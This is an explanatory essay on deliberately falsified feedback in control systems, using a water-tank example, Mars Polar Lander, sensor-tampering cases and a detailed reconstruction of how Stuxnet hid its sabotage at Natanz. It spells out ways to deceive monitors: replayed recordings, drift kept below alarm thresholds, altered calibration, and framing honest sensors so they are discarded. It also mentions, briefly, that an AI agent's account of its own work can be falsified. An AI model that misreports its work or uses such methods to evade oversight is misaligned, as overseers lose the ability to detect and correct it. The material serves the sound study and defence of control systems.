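# False feedback in control loops: analysing accidents and oversight when a system's reports may be deceptive

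## Control loops and the assumption of honest feedback

False feedback is information that someone has deliberately made to misrepresent the state of a process, so that whoever controls the process acts on a wrong picture of it. A centrifuge's speed reading, a ship's satellite position, a factory's test records and an AI agent's account of its own work can all be falsified. Engineers who study accidents have mostly dealt with unintentional failures of feedback, such as a broken gauge, a late message or a missing display. Deliberate falsification enters the control loop at the same places, but some of the usual protections against error work badly against it.

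### The loop

A controller is the person, program or organisation that issues commands to keep a process within limits. The commands reach the controlled process through actuators such as valves and motors, and sensors measure the process. Feedback is any information that returns to the controller, whether from sensors or by another route. The controller uses feedback to maintain a process model, which is a belief about the state of the process and how it behaves. This model may be a person's mental model or just the values of a few variables in a program. The control algorithm is the rule that turns this belief into the next command.

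This section and later ones use a water tank as an example. The tank has a base of 2 square metres and overflows when the water is 3.0 m deep. A pump adds 0.2 cubic metres a minute when it is on, and a drain constantly removes 0.1. A sensor measures the level, and the controller starts the pump at 0.8 m and stops it at 1.2 m. With the pump on, the tank gains 0.1 cubic metres a minute, so the level rises by 0.05 m a minute. With the pump off, the level falls at the same rate. In normal running, the level rises for eight minutes, then falls for eight, and stays at least 1.8 m below the rim.

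Now let the reading stick at 0.9 m while the pump runs. The controller's belief is that the level is still below the stopping point, so the pump stays on. The real level passes 1.2 m after six minutes and reaches the rim after 42, since (3.0 − 0.9) / 0.05 = 42. The pump and the drain work perfectly the whole time, and the program does exactly what its designer wanted. (If the reading sticks at 0.9 m while the pump is off, the tank runs dry in 18 minutes instead.)

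### STAMP and the four kinds of unsafe command

Older methods of accident analysis trace a loss back through a chain of failed parts, which for the tank would end at the sensor. STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), the accident model of the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the control loop. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson treats safety as a control problem, in which a loss happens when people, machines and software together break a constraint that the system had to keep. For the tank, the constraint is that the level stays below 3.0 m. A failed part can break this constraint, but so can parts that all work as designed if the design is wrong.

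Controllers in this model include managers and regulators, so control loops are stacked in levels. A plant's managers control its operators, a regulator controls the company, and each depends on feedback from the level below.

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular situation. Leveson and Thomas (2018) distinguish four kinds in their handbook on the method and say the list is provably complete.

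| What goes wrong with the command | In the tank |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | No stop command as the level climbs towards the rim |
| The controller gives it | A start command with the level already just under the rim |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A stop command more than 36 minutes after the level passes 1.2 m |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | A "run" signal that the controller holds until the tank overflows |

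The last row applies only if the pump runs for as long as the controller holds a signal. If "start" and "stop" are separate commands, the same problem takes the form of a late "stop" command.

### What STPA and CAST are for

Two methods apply STAMP. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) looks for hazards before a loss, preferably while the design is still easy to change. CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) explains a loss afterwards. MIT OpenCourseWare's 2016 lecture notes, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, present both methods as using the same model, STPA to find inadequate control in a design and CAST to find the inadequate control that caused an accident.

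An analyst using STPA first names the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that lead to them. The analyst then draws the control loops, asks when each command would be unsafe, and works backwards from every unsafe command to the reasons a controller might give it.

Leveson and Thomas require the analyst to word an unsafe command in terms of the real condition of the process, leaving out the controller's belief. For the tank, "the controller keeps the pump on while the level is at 2.9 m" would be correct. "The controller keeps the pump on when it believes the level is 0.9 m" would be a mistake at that stage, because the belief is a cause and causes belong to the last step. This rule makes the analyst write down truth and belief separately, and every case of deception depends on the difference between them (here called a process model inconsistency).

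In that last step, the handbook lists four ways a process model can become wrong: the feedback is incorrect, the controller misreads or ignores correct feedback, the feedback doesn't arrive when the controller needs it, or the design never provided for it. The analyst then has to explain why this happened, for example because the sensor failed, lost power or changed with age. A sensor can also mislead while measuring correctly, as when a wheel-speed sensor reads zero because the wheel has locked while the aircraft is still moving.

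An analyst using CAST starts from the loss and works out why each controller's decisions made sense at the time. Leveson applies it to the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, where operators restarting a reactor added heat when it was already too hot. Their temperature readings were incomplete and partly wrong, and they had no figure for how fast the temperature was rising. The catalyst's composition had changed over the years so that it could react with ethylbenzene, the chemical they were heating. Nobody had tested it again, and the operators, like the plant's designers, were sure that no such reaction was possible. At the regulatory level, Dutch inspectors checked that the company had the right written procedures but made only a few spot checks on whether anyone followed them, so what the regulator knew about the plant came largely from the company's own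 documents.

It is still unclear how much STPA improves on older techniques in the process industry. The comparison Leveson rates as most scientific took place at a fertiliser plant. An experienced team using HAZOP, the industry's usual technique, produced 436 actions but missed a design flaw that contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size found the flaw, and neither team knew about the fire. The comparison covers only one plant, and Leveson is hardly neutral, though she acknowledges that such comparisons are only beginning.

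### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999. It stopped transmitting before it entered the atmosphere, as planned, but never resumed. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission, appointed a Special Review Board to find out why. The board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) identifies a premature shutdown of the descent engines as the probable cause.

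The controller here was the flight software, and the command was to shut off the engines. Each of the three landing legs had a magnetic sensor that sent a signal when the leg touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the designers let a signal from any one leg trigger the shutdown. The software read each sensor 100 times a second and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row.

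At about 1,500 m the legs swung into their landing position, and the jolt set off the sensors. The JPL Special Review Board reported that these false signals lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds on average in tests. A signal of 20 milliseconds or more always covered two readings, and the software then stored the value "true" for touchdown. That value remained after the signal ended because no line of code reset it.

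About a minute later the radar detected an altitude of 40 m, and the software checked the health of the sensors. It would have marked as failed any sensor that was signalling contact at that moment, but the legs had stopped shaking long before, so all the sensors passed. The old "true" was still in memory, and nothing now prevented it from triggering the command to cut the engines. By the board's estimate, the lander fell the rest of the way and hit the surface at about 22 metres a second.

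The system engineers had required that the software not use the sensor data until the last part of the descent. The software specification omitted this requirement but kept another, to begin sampling early so that the load on the processor stayed even. A leg test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signals. Two weeks later, the team reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors.

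A team of over 50 senior JPL experts had one more chance to catch the error before the landing, when they drew up a list of possible failures that included a premature touchdown signal. Their feedback about the code was the contractor's description of it, which was wrong and left them with no concerns.

Since the lander sent no data during its descent, the diagnosis rests on tests and a reading of the program. The board could not exclude other failures but had "little doubt" about this one, and its evidence is good. Engineers twice deployed the legs of the next Mars lander in a cold vacuum chamber, and both times at least one leg gave a signal long enough to shut down the engines. A test engineer on that later project had found the flaw by luck, after pressing a touchdown button too early, releasing it, and seeing the engines still shut down prematurely.

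Leveson, in *Engineering a Safer and More Secure World* (2019), classifies the loss as an accident in which no component failed. Having three sensors did not help. A false signal from one leg was enough, and in both chamber tests all three legs gave false signals because the same movement shook each of them.

### Faulty feedback and false feedback

The signals from the legs were faulty feedback: wrong, but by accident. The term false feedback is kept here for errors that somebody intends.

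STAMP allows for faulty feedback. Leveson and Thomas warn that a feedback path in a diagram does not guarantee that the feedback will arrive or be accurate. Leveson names feedback that is "incorrect, missing, or delayed" among the sources of a wrong process model, and the MIT OpenCourseWare notes add inaccurate measurement. The basic model does not, however, include an agent at the other end of the feedback path who knows what the controller expects to see and chooses errors that fit those expectations.

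Leveson and Thomas treat adversaries as "one additional possibility". After listing the accidental causes of bad feedback, the analyst asks how someone could inject, spoof, tamper with or intercept it. STPA-Sec, an extension of the method, takes this further. Leveson writes that STPA does not distinguish between intentional and unintentional causes, and there is a sound argument for this. In her 2019 slides, she discusses Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges, and observes that a wrong belief about their speed "could be inadvertent or deliberate". A mechanical limiter holds the speed down in either case. Similarly, a wide enough overflow pipe at 2.5 m protects the tank whatever the reason for the bad reading.

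The argument is much weaker where the protection compares one reading with another. Suppose the tank's level sensor is wearing out and under-reads by another centimetre every minute. The controller keeps the *reading* between 0.8 and 1.2 m while the real level rises, and the tank overflows after a little over three hours. If the tank has a second gauge and an alarm that sounds when the two readings differ by more than 5 cm, the alarm sounds after five minutes.

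Suppose that a person who can alter both gauges makes their readings drift downward by the same centimetre a minute. The readings agree throughout and the alarm stays silent. On the display, the tank fills and empties between its usual marks. Comparing the gauges will never reveal the tampering, but an operator with a stopwatch might notice that filling takes ten minutes and emptying less than seven, where each used to take eight.

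Two gauges rarely give the same wrong reading by chance. If each goes wrong on one day in a thousand, independently of the other, both go wrong on the same day about once in a million days, and to agree they would still have to err by the same amount in the same direction. This calculation fails when faults share a cause, as they did on the lander's legs, and Leveson cautions that such common-mode failures can defeat redundancy. But faults with a common cause need not match, and in the first chamber test the three legs gave signals of 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds. A forger can make all three signals identical, or make them differ by as much as working sensors normally do.

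Mars Polar Lander's health check had the same kind of gap. Engineers had tested it against a sensor stuck permanently on, and it caught that fault. The noise from the legs got through because it happened to last long enough to count and ended before the check began. That timing was accidental, but anyone who had read the code could have planned it, using a 20-millisecond pulse on any one leg that started after sampling began and ended before the lander came down to 40 m.

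## Tracing where feedback can be falsified

The first practical step in analysing deception is to list the places where feedback could be falsified. The analyst draws the control loop and identifies who could change the information on each feedback path. To deliberately falsify Mars Polar Lander's touchdown feedback, for example, someone would have needed access to a leg sensor, its wiring or the memory that held the touchdown value.

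The teaching slides of Thomas (2020) trace the chain of causes behind an unsafe command back to something like a sensor failure. When the cause is deliberate, the chain ends with someone who had access. For the water tank, that could be the technician who services the level sensor, the firm that programs the controller remotely or the supervisor who writes the weekly report. The analyst also notes anyone who can change more than one path.

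### Seven places in the loop

Cardenas (2021), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, identifies eight points where someone can attack a control system, from the sensors to the supervisory computers. Some of these concern commands, but the table below covers only feedback and extends beyond the control room to the log and the written report. A check still works if it uses information from before the point of falsification or from a path that bypasses it.

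| Place | What someone might do to the tank | Checks already lost | Checks that still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity at the sensor | Enclose the sensor in a pipe with its own water level | Electrical tests of the sensor, every record of its signal | A gauge elsewhere in the tank, a visit to the sensor |
| Calibration | Change the constants that turn the signal into metres | Tests of the sensor and cable, all readings in metres | A dipstick, a separate copy of the right constants |
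| Link | Replace the signal on its way to the controller | Comparison of controller, display and log | A reading at the sensor itself, a cryptographic signature if the forger lacks the key |
| Controller's memory | Load a program that keeps the pump on and reports normal levels | Display, log, monitoring of traffic to the control room | Monitoring of the cables to pump and sensor, comparison with a clean copy of the program |
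| Display | Show 1.0 m whatever the level | The operator's judgement from that screen | Automatic control, the log |
| Log | Rewrite last night's levels | Any investigation that relies on the log | Live control, copies elsewhere, the pump's electricity meter |
| Written report | State that the level never passed 1.2 m | Supervision by anyone who reads only the report | All the records behind it |

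A suspected case of falsification at the sensor occurred in Paris on 15 April 2026, when the temperature reading at Charles de Gaulle airport suddenly rose above that anywhere else in the city. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an anonymous user of the betting site Polymarket, who had wagered on a high of 22 °C, collected $21,398. Meteorologists concluded that the rise could not be natural. The national weather service, Météo-France, filed a formal complaint of tampering, according to Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*. In a statement that appears in Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026), it cited physical findings on the instrument and an analysis of the data. Comparison with other stations, knowledge of the physics of weather and inspection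 of the instrument all still worked as checks, but none stopped the payout.

Encrypting the airport's data would have made no difference. As Gollmann (2012) explains in *Veracity, Plausibility, and Reputation*, a secure network that receives false data will deliver it securely. A forger can sometimes falsify a reading without touching the sensor. Cardenas describes attacks in which sound from a loudspeaker disturbs a drone's gyroscope, and others in which the wires between a sensor and its controller act as an antenna for a false signal.

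Changing the calibration is less conspicuous. Many industrial sensors send a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, which the control system converts into physical units. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) gives the formula for a working water treatment testbed. It uses four constants, which are the lowest and highest signals and their corresponding physical values. If 4 milliamps represents 0 m in the tank and 20 represents 3.2 m, someone who changes the 3.2 to 1.6 makes every reading half the real level. The controller then starts the pump when the water is actually at 1.6 m and stops it at 2.4 m, which is 0.6 m below the rim instead of 1.8 m. The sensor and cable pass every test, but filling now takes 16 minutes instead of eight. If the forger enters 1.2 instead, the reading is only 1.125 m when the water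 reaches the rim, which is too low to stop the pump, so the tank overflows.

A forger can replace readings on the link between field devices and controllers without touching either. Urbina and colleagues inserted software on this link in the testbed that altered the messages and recalculated their checksums, which are used to detect accidental corruption. When a tank held 0.5 m of water, a false reading of 0.1 m made the controller start the pump and keep filling the tank towards an overflow. Every stage of the plant had a backup controller, but the backups neither prevented nor revealed similar attacks on the water's acidity, since a backup that receives the same false readings will make the same mistake.

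An attacker on the link can also impersonate a whole station. In 2000, a contractor in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used radios and stolen software to make his laptop impersonate a sewage pumping station. Cardenas reports that he released more than 750,000 gallons of untreated sewage over three months. Cryptographic signatures make such impersonation much harder, but they protect a message only between the point where it is signed and the point where it is checked. Cardenas warns that add-on devices that secure older equipment's traffic no longer help once an attacker controls the equipment at one end.

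The pump's status message is also feedback, and an analyst who considers only sensors will miss it. In another of the testbed attacks, an acid pump stayed on after being commanded to switch off, but reported that it was off. The acidity sensor still gave correct readings, and a check that added up small deviations over time raised an alarm. In the tank, if the pump falsely reported "off", the level would reveal it by rising 5 cm a minute when it should be falling.

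Such a check works only if some of the equipment is trustworthy. Urbina and colleagues consider a monitor on the wiring between the controller, sensors and actuators. If two of these three are trustworthy, the monitor can detect an attack on the third. If only the sensors are trustworthy, it can still detect most attacks, with exceptions that depend on the dynamics of the process. If only the controller or only the actuators are trustworthy, an attack can go undetected.

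These results depend on where the monitor is placed. Urbina and colleagues found that many published methods monitor only the network between the controllers and the control room, and so assume that the controllers' reports are true. Such a monitor misses a controller that sends one thing to the machines and another to the operators, as controllers infected with Stuxnet did.

Attackers still target controllers and displays together. According to the FBI and CISA's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), intruders in several sectors tampered with project files, which hold a controller's program and settings, and manipulated the data on operators' screens. In July 2026, the FBI and CISA added guidance on finding malicious changes in reusable code modules.

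When someone falsifies only the log or the written report, the true readings still exist earlier in the loop, but someone has to look at them. If someone had forged the documents that the Dutch inspectors at Moerdijk relied on, the evidence would have been inside the plant, where the inspectors made few checks. A log can also affect later commands, for instance if a program schedules today's pumping from yesterday's logged levels.

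### What false feedback makes a controller do

False feedback can provoke a harmful command. With the tank at 1.1 m and the pump off, a false reading of 0.7 m makes the controller start the pump. One false reading does little harm here, because the next true reading shows 1.1 m and the pump stops two minutes later, when the level reaches 1.2 m. To cause an overflow, a forger must keep falsifying the level for 38 minutes. A single false signal is enough to cause serious harm only when nobody can reverse the command, as when the lander cut its engines.

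False feedback can also suppress a correction that the process needs. Suppose someone closes the tank's drain just as the pump starts at 0.8 m, and replays a recording of a normal 16-minute cycle to the controller. The controller runs the pump for eight minutes and leaves it off for eight, as usual. But with the drain shut, each run adds 0.8 m and nothing flows out, so the tank overflows after 38 minutes. With true readings, the controller would have stopped the pump after four minutes and kept it off.

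The remaining harm is that the controller comes to distrust true readings. Suppose the tank has three gauges, and the controller discards any gauge that differs from the other two by more than 5 cm. A forger who controls two of them makes both readings drift below the true level at 1 cm a minute. Soon after the fifth minute, the controller discards the only accurate gauge.

Real systems have rules of this kind. Cardenas explains that automatic fault handling usually recovers by removing the "faulty" sensor when enough others remain. Kim, Tong and Thomas (2013), in *Data Framing Attack on State Estimation*, designed an attack on power grids that exploits this by making correct meters look like the source of bad data, so that the control centre discards their readings. The attacker needs to control only half of a critical set of measurements, one whose loss would leave the centre unable to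 determine the state of the grid, to shift the centre's estimate by any amount. People can also learn to distrust an instrument. If someone sets off a false high-level alarm every night for a month, the night shift will probably start to ignore it.

In each case the analyst should also ask whether the false signal deceives the automatic controller, a person or both. If a forger alters only the signal to the tank's controller and the operator's display uses a separate gauge, the operator can see the water pass 1.2 m and has 36 minutes to stop the pump. If the forger alters only the display, the controller keeps the real level at about 1 m, but an operator who sees 2.9 m may switch the pump off by hand, and the tank then runs dry 20 minutes later. Falsifying the level at the sensor deceives both the controller and the operator, so nothing prompts either to intervene.

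Deceiving a person may take more care than deceiving a program. A constant reading of 0.9 m is enough to make the program keep the pump on, but an operator used to seeing the level rise and fall may question a flat line.

### Known models and ground truth

A controller that knew everything the process could do would recognise an impossible report, so a better process model might help. Damodaran and Rowe (2019), in *Limitations on Observability of Effects in Cyber-Physical Systems*, examine how much a better model can help. They define process model inconsistency by comparing two models of the same process.

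The known model is the controller's model of the process. It consists of the variables the controller stores, the states it recognises, a rule that maps the variables' values to states, and the transitions it expects between states. The ground-truth model has the same parts but describes what the process can really do, including under the faults and attacks the analyst is considering. Nobody is expected to build the ground-truth model, which serves only as a standard of comparison.

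A known model is incorrect if it contains a state or transition that doesn't exist in reality, and incomplete if it lacks one that does. Incorrectness often does no harm to security, because a safety proof that also covers nonexistent states still holds for the real ones. Incompleteness is more dangerous, because the proof doesn't cover the missing states.

The example is an elevator whose controller stores two variables, one for the car door and one for the motor.

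| Door | Motor | State the controller assigns |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | On or off | Running |
| Open | Off | Stopped |
| Open | On | None |

The designers left out the last combination because the motor should never run with the door open. It is also the only combination that breaks the safety rule, and the controller's response to it depends on details of the program. Adding an "error" state would be easy here, but in a larger system the programmers may not think of every combination that needs one.

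In this formalism, an inconsistency is a real transition that the controller either cannot assign to any states or assigns to the wrong ones. Damodaran and Rowe prove that if the known model is incomplete, the real process contains either such an inconsistency or a transition that the model doesn't allow for but the controller observes correctly.

If a transition missing from the known model begins or ends in a state that is also missing, the controller can at best assign that state wrongly to a known one. If both states are known, the controller may still misread one of them, which is also an inconsistency. Otherwise, it reads both correctly and detects an unexpected change. In the tank, this would happen if the wall split and the level really fell from 1.3 m to 0.5 m between two readings. The program may then raise an alarm or ignore the jump.

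The proof only sorts cases, so an analyst can't use it to predict the outcome of a particular attack. Its converse is false, which matters more for deception. An inconsistency can arise even when the model is complete. Suppose the elevator's controller receives a signal that the car went up one floor when it went down one. Both movements are possible and included in the model, so a controller with a complete and correct model can still be deceived. A reading of 1.0 m from a tank that holds 2.5 m can deceive a controller in the same way. Damodaran and Rowe conclude that improving the model may not be enough and that the system as a whole has to change.

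They apply the idea to a cash machine. A thief fits a device that holds back the banknotes, and the machine's program moves on to "take cash" as if the customer had received them. The program's reports alone will not reveal this theft, because the machine has no sensor for it. A timer that detects notes still in the tray might catch it.

The formalism leaves out probability, so it treats an inconsistency that occurs once in a century the same as one that occurs every day. It also assigns no penalty to false alarms. Yet, as Urbina and colleagues observe, a detector that raises an alarm at every moment would be useless even though it would catch every attack.

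Damodaran and Rowe's definitions also leave out what the adversary knows. In the testbed, the sudden drop in the reading from 0.5 m to 0.1 m set off the alarm at once, but a forger who knew the alarm's threshold could change the reading slowly enough to stay below it. The definitions class both as incorrect observations of the level.

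## Stuxnet: what was falsified and who was deceived

An attacker who wants to keep falsified readings below an alarm's threshold has to know the plant. The people who attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz knew how it grouped its centrifuges, which valves joined them and what the operators normally saw on their screens. They used Stuxnet, which altered the plant's programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that read sensors and drive valves and motors. An antivirus company in Belarus found it in June 2010. The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), which relies on participants' accounts, describes a secret US programme that began under President Bush.

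Stuxnet contained two attacks on the same centrifuges. One raised the gas pressure inside them and the other changed their speed. The attacks deceived different controllers by different means, though popular accounts often merge them.

The evidence for both is indirect. Researchers worked out the mechanisms from the code and much of the plant's layout from footage on Iranian television. The figures on damage come from international inspectors who counted centrifuges. The control-system security specialist Langner (2011) wrote that the code shows for certain what Stuxnet's makers intended, but not what happened at Natanz.

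### A plant used to breakages

A centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the lighter uranium separates from the heavier. Iran's model, the IR-1, was an old design that broke often. At Natanz, Iran connected them in cascades of 164 centrifuges, and each cascade had 15 stages. Gas entered at stage 10 and left at the two ends, enriched at one and depleted at the other.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes the protection system that let the plant run despite the breakages. When a centrifuge vibrated too much, the system closed three valves around it, and its dot on the operators' screens changed from green to grey. Engineers then replaced the centrifuge while the rest of the cascade kept running.

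If several centrifuges in one stage were isolated at once, the pressure in the others would rise. Each stage therefore had an exhaust valve with its own small pressure controller. When the pressure passed a set limit, the controller opened the valve and the surplus gas escaped into a dump line.

The pressure had to stay near vacuum. A moderate rise puts more gas in each centrifuge and more stress on its rotor, and at a high enough pressure the gas turns solid. Three kinds of controller could respond to a rise: the operators, the small pressure controllers, and the main controller, which handled up to six cascades.

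### The overpressure attack

Someone submitted the oldest known version of Stuxnet to a public malware scanner in November 2007, but nobody recognised it for years. The security company Symantec's report *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013) reconstructs that version's attack step by step.

The attack code sat inside the main controller, between the legitimate program and the electrical signals to and from the plant. At first it passed these signals on unchanged and waited, sometimes for a month or more. The attack started only if the valves had kept their positions for 300 successive readings, most pressures were in the expected range and the cascades had been running long enough. A recording made in this steady state would look normal at almost any later time.

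The code then copied the controller's inputs once a second for 21 seconds. During the attack, it fed this recording to the legitimate program repeatedly. That program kept calculating, but its commands no longer reached the valves. Langner explains that the recording also reached the operators' screens and any alarm routines. It was mainly meant to mislead the operators and keep alarms from going off, since the program couldn't have corrected the pressure without control of the valves, even with true readings.

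While the recording played, the attack code closed the isolation valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges. It shut off the two stages at each end completely and left the feed stage fully open. Gas kept flowing in and had no normal way out, so the pressure rose in the remaining 54 machines. The unsafe control actions were closing these valves while the feed stayed open and leaving the exhaust valves shut as the pressure rose.

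The exhaust valves were difficult because each had a separate pressure controller that would have responded to the rise. Langner assumes, "with some uncertainty left", that the attackers changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these controllers read any signal as normal pressure. In the water tank, the equivalent would be changing the constants that convert the sensor's current into metres. The sensors at the feed and the two outlets needed the same change, because an extreme reading there would otherwise have closed the feed valves and set off an alarm.

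This recalibration is an inference about how the attackers did it, but later in the same paper Langner lists it without qualification among the techniques that can be learned from Stuxnet. McDonald and colleagues don't describe a recalibration. They report that the code stored normal pressure readings for replay and opened valves at the end of one cascade to obtain a low reading for later use.

The two accounts also differ on how the attack ended. In Langner's account, the exhaust valves stay closed throughout, and the code stops the attack when the state of the centrifuges (most likely their vibration) suggests that it has done enough. According to McDonald and colleagues, the code waited until the pressure near the feed stage exceeded five times its expected value or a time limit ran out, which could take about two hours. It then opened nearly all of the auxiliary valves for about three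 minutes and continued to show false readings for another seven.

Many of those valves probably led to the dump line, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), so opening them would have emptied the cascade. In both accounts, nothing relieves the pressure while it is rising.

Over two hours, the 21-second recording would have repeated about 340 times. Real pressure readings fluctuate a little and would almost never repeat in exactly the same order, so someone who thought to look for the loop might have found it in a detailed log.

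Researchers first found this attack as leftover code in a later version of Stuxnet. Symantec, in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), judged the code unfinished and disabled. Langner objected that laboratory tests showed Stuxnet checking controllers for a block of data, which would make little sense if the code had never been in use. The older version contained the missing parts, which largely settled the dispute. In his 2013 paper, Langner accepts that the later version no longer ran the attack.

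### The rotor-speed attack

The later version, from 2009, attacked a different control loop. In this loop, a smaller controller sent speed commands to frequency converters, the programmable power supplies that set the speed of the 164 motors in one cascade. The converters sent back the actual speeds, and the controller's program stored them in memory, where display software could read them.

Symantec found that the attack code first monitored the converters' reports for about 13 days to confirm that the motors were running in the expected range. It then commanded 1,410 revolutions a second for 15 minutes. After about 27 days of normal running, it commanded the motors to slow to two revolutions a second and return to 1,064, which took 50 minutes in all. The two runs alternated from then on. In revolutions a minute, the unit Langner uses, the first run takes the rotors from their normal 63,000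 to 84,600, and the second takes them down to 120 and back.

Spinning too fast can tear a rotor apart. Slowing down is also dangerous because the rotor vibrates and can break each time it passes through a critical speed.

These are the speeds the code commanded, and the rotors may not have reached them. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) uses the rate at which Stuxnet told one make of converter to accelerate, about 0.35 revolutions per second every second. At that rate, a rotor would have reached 1,324 or 1,381 revolutions per second after 15 minutes, depending on its starting speed, which is below the roughly 1,400 to 1,432 at which the material fails. A rotor might still have broken from vibration as it sped up. In the other run, which slowed the rotors, the speed may have fallen by less than 200 revolutions per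 second before the attack ended, far short of the near standstill that Langner describes.

### Old values instead of a recording

Stuxnet replayed its 21-second recording only in the overpressure attack. In the best-known account, it recorded the rotors' normal speed and replayed it while they raced, but Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. The method would not have worked on the smaller controller.

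During the speed attack, the code suspended the legitimate program for up to an hour. Nothing then copied new speeds from the converters into the controller's memory, so any display that read this memory would have kept showing the speed from before the attack. Mars Polar Lander's software also acted on an old value that nobody had cleared, but that was an accident.

Centrifuges normally run at a constant speed, so an operator would expect an unchanging speed reading, though an unchanging reading might look suspicious on the water tank.

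According to Symantec's dossier, however, Stuxnet did record the earlier speeds and played them back to WinCC, the Siemens display software, through an altered program library on the Windows computer. This replay took place between the controller and the screen, not in the controller itself, so it is compatible with Langner's description of the controller. A comparison by McDonald and colleagues gives Symantec's account some support, because later versions intercepted more of that library's functions than the oldest one did, including some whose names suggest that they read and write variables.

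But Langner could not find WinCC screens in any footage of the Natanz control rooms, though there may have been some elsewhere in the plant. The controller was not running its normal program and received no recording, so the popular story is wrong about that part. It is still unclear whether a recording of the speed reached anyone's screen.

| Who relied on the feedback | Overpressure attack | Rotor-speed attack |
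|---|---|---|
| Legitimate program in the controller | A 21-second recording in a loop | Nothing, because the attack code had suspended it |
| Pressure controllers of the stages | Readings with a false calibration, as Langner assumes | True readings |
| Operators at their screens | The same 21-second recording | Old speeds from memory, or recorded ones according to Symantec |
| Engineers who read back the controller's program | A copy without the attack code | A copy without the attack code |

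The last row concerns people who already suspected a problem with the controller. When an engineer tried to view its program, the altered library on the Windows computer returned a cleaned copy and left Stuxnet's blocks off the list. Comparing the program with a known good version on an infected computer would therefore have revealed nothing, though Symantec notes that the changes were recognisable on a clean one.

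### What the attackers left alone

Stuxnet did not falsify the noise in the cascade hall. Langner argues that experienced staff would have heard 164 or more rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection. Even a drop of 200 revolutions a second, from 1,064 to 864, would have lowered the hum by three to four semitones, assuming its pitch follows the rotors' speed. It is not known whether anyone heard the change. A sensor that measured the speed independently of the controller would also have detected it.

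The speed attack also left the protection system working, although the attackers already had code that could disable it. If a rotor cracked, the valves closed and a grey dot appeared on the screen. The display therefore correctly showed the operators that centrifuges were failing, but the false or outdated speeds hid the cause.

Anyone who searched could have found other traces. In Langner's laboratory, an infected WinCC computer queried the controllers every five seconds for data that Stuxnet had put there, and he thinks a specialist would have noticed this traffic within hours. The engineering software's diagnostic functions could also have shown that the legitimate program was not running. But broken IR-1 centrifuges did not give the staff a reason to investigate the speed control.

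### Wear instead of sudden destruction

Centrifuges at Natanz failed often enough that damage from the attack could pass for ordinary breakdowns. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visited the plant, told Albright and colleagues that as many as 10% of the centrifuges could fail in a year. Iran showed no embarrassment about such failures. An official press photograph from 2008 shows the president in front of a screen on which two centrifuges are marked as isolated.

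If hundreds of machines had failed in the same minute, Iranian engineers would have examined the wreckage, and Langner believes they would have found the cause fairly easily. A few more failures each month looked like the usual trouble. He estimates that well over half the cost of developing Stuxnet went toward hiding the attack.

Sudden destruction would also have gained the attackers little. In the summer of 2010, Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had some 5,000 in reserve. Langner estimates that destroying every working machine at once would have delayed the nuclear programme by no more than the two years he attributes to Stuxnet. Unexplained failures also made engineers doubt their own competence. According to WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), an account of the journalist David Sanger's reporting, the Iranians fired staff and took centrifuges out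 of service while they searched for the cause.

Quiet sabotage of this kind may also have taken other forms. *Researchers find malware that may have aimed to slow down Iran's nuclear program* (Fountain, 2026) reports on malware that distorted calculations, probably for the same purpose.

The preference for wear is an inference from the code, and it is stronger for the overpressure attack. That code monitored the pressure closely and stopped the attack by itself, although the gas would have solidified if it had done nothing. However, the Institute for Science and International Security puts the normal pressure at the rotor wall at about 20 to 30 torr, and the gas solidifies at about 130. The attack's limit was five times the normal pressure, or 100 to 150 torr, so an attack that reached it could have destroyed centrifuges immediately.

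The evidence about the aim of the speed attack is mixed. The long pauses and the working protection system fit a plan to cause gradual damage. But the institute concludes from the change of method that the attackers wanted to break more centrifuges than the first attack could. McDonald and colleagues also suspect that the older version had not fully met its makers' goals. Langner agrees that the attackers had become less careful about being discovered, and suggests that they may have been experimenting with a new kind of weapon.

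### How much damage Stuxnet did

The usual figure of 1,000 destroyed centrifuges comes from Albright and colleagues at the institute, who compared the IAEA's quarterly reports and concluded that Iran replaced about that many in late 2009 or early 2010. Most of the trouble was in one of the plant's three modules, where 11 of 18 cascades had disconnected centrifuges by the end of January 2010.

That is far more than ordinary breakage would explain. In November 2009, 5,904 centrifuges in 36 cascades were enriching uranium or under vacuum. At a breakage rate of 10% a year, about 150 would break in three months.

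The link to Stuxnet is plausible. The speed in the code, 1,064 revolutions a second, matches the IR-1's nominal speed, which a government official had given the institute in 2008. The earliest known version of the speed attack dates from June 2009. President Ahmadinejad admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges". The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said his staff had caught the virus before it did any harm.

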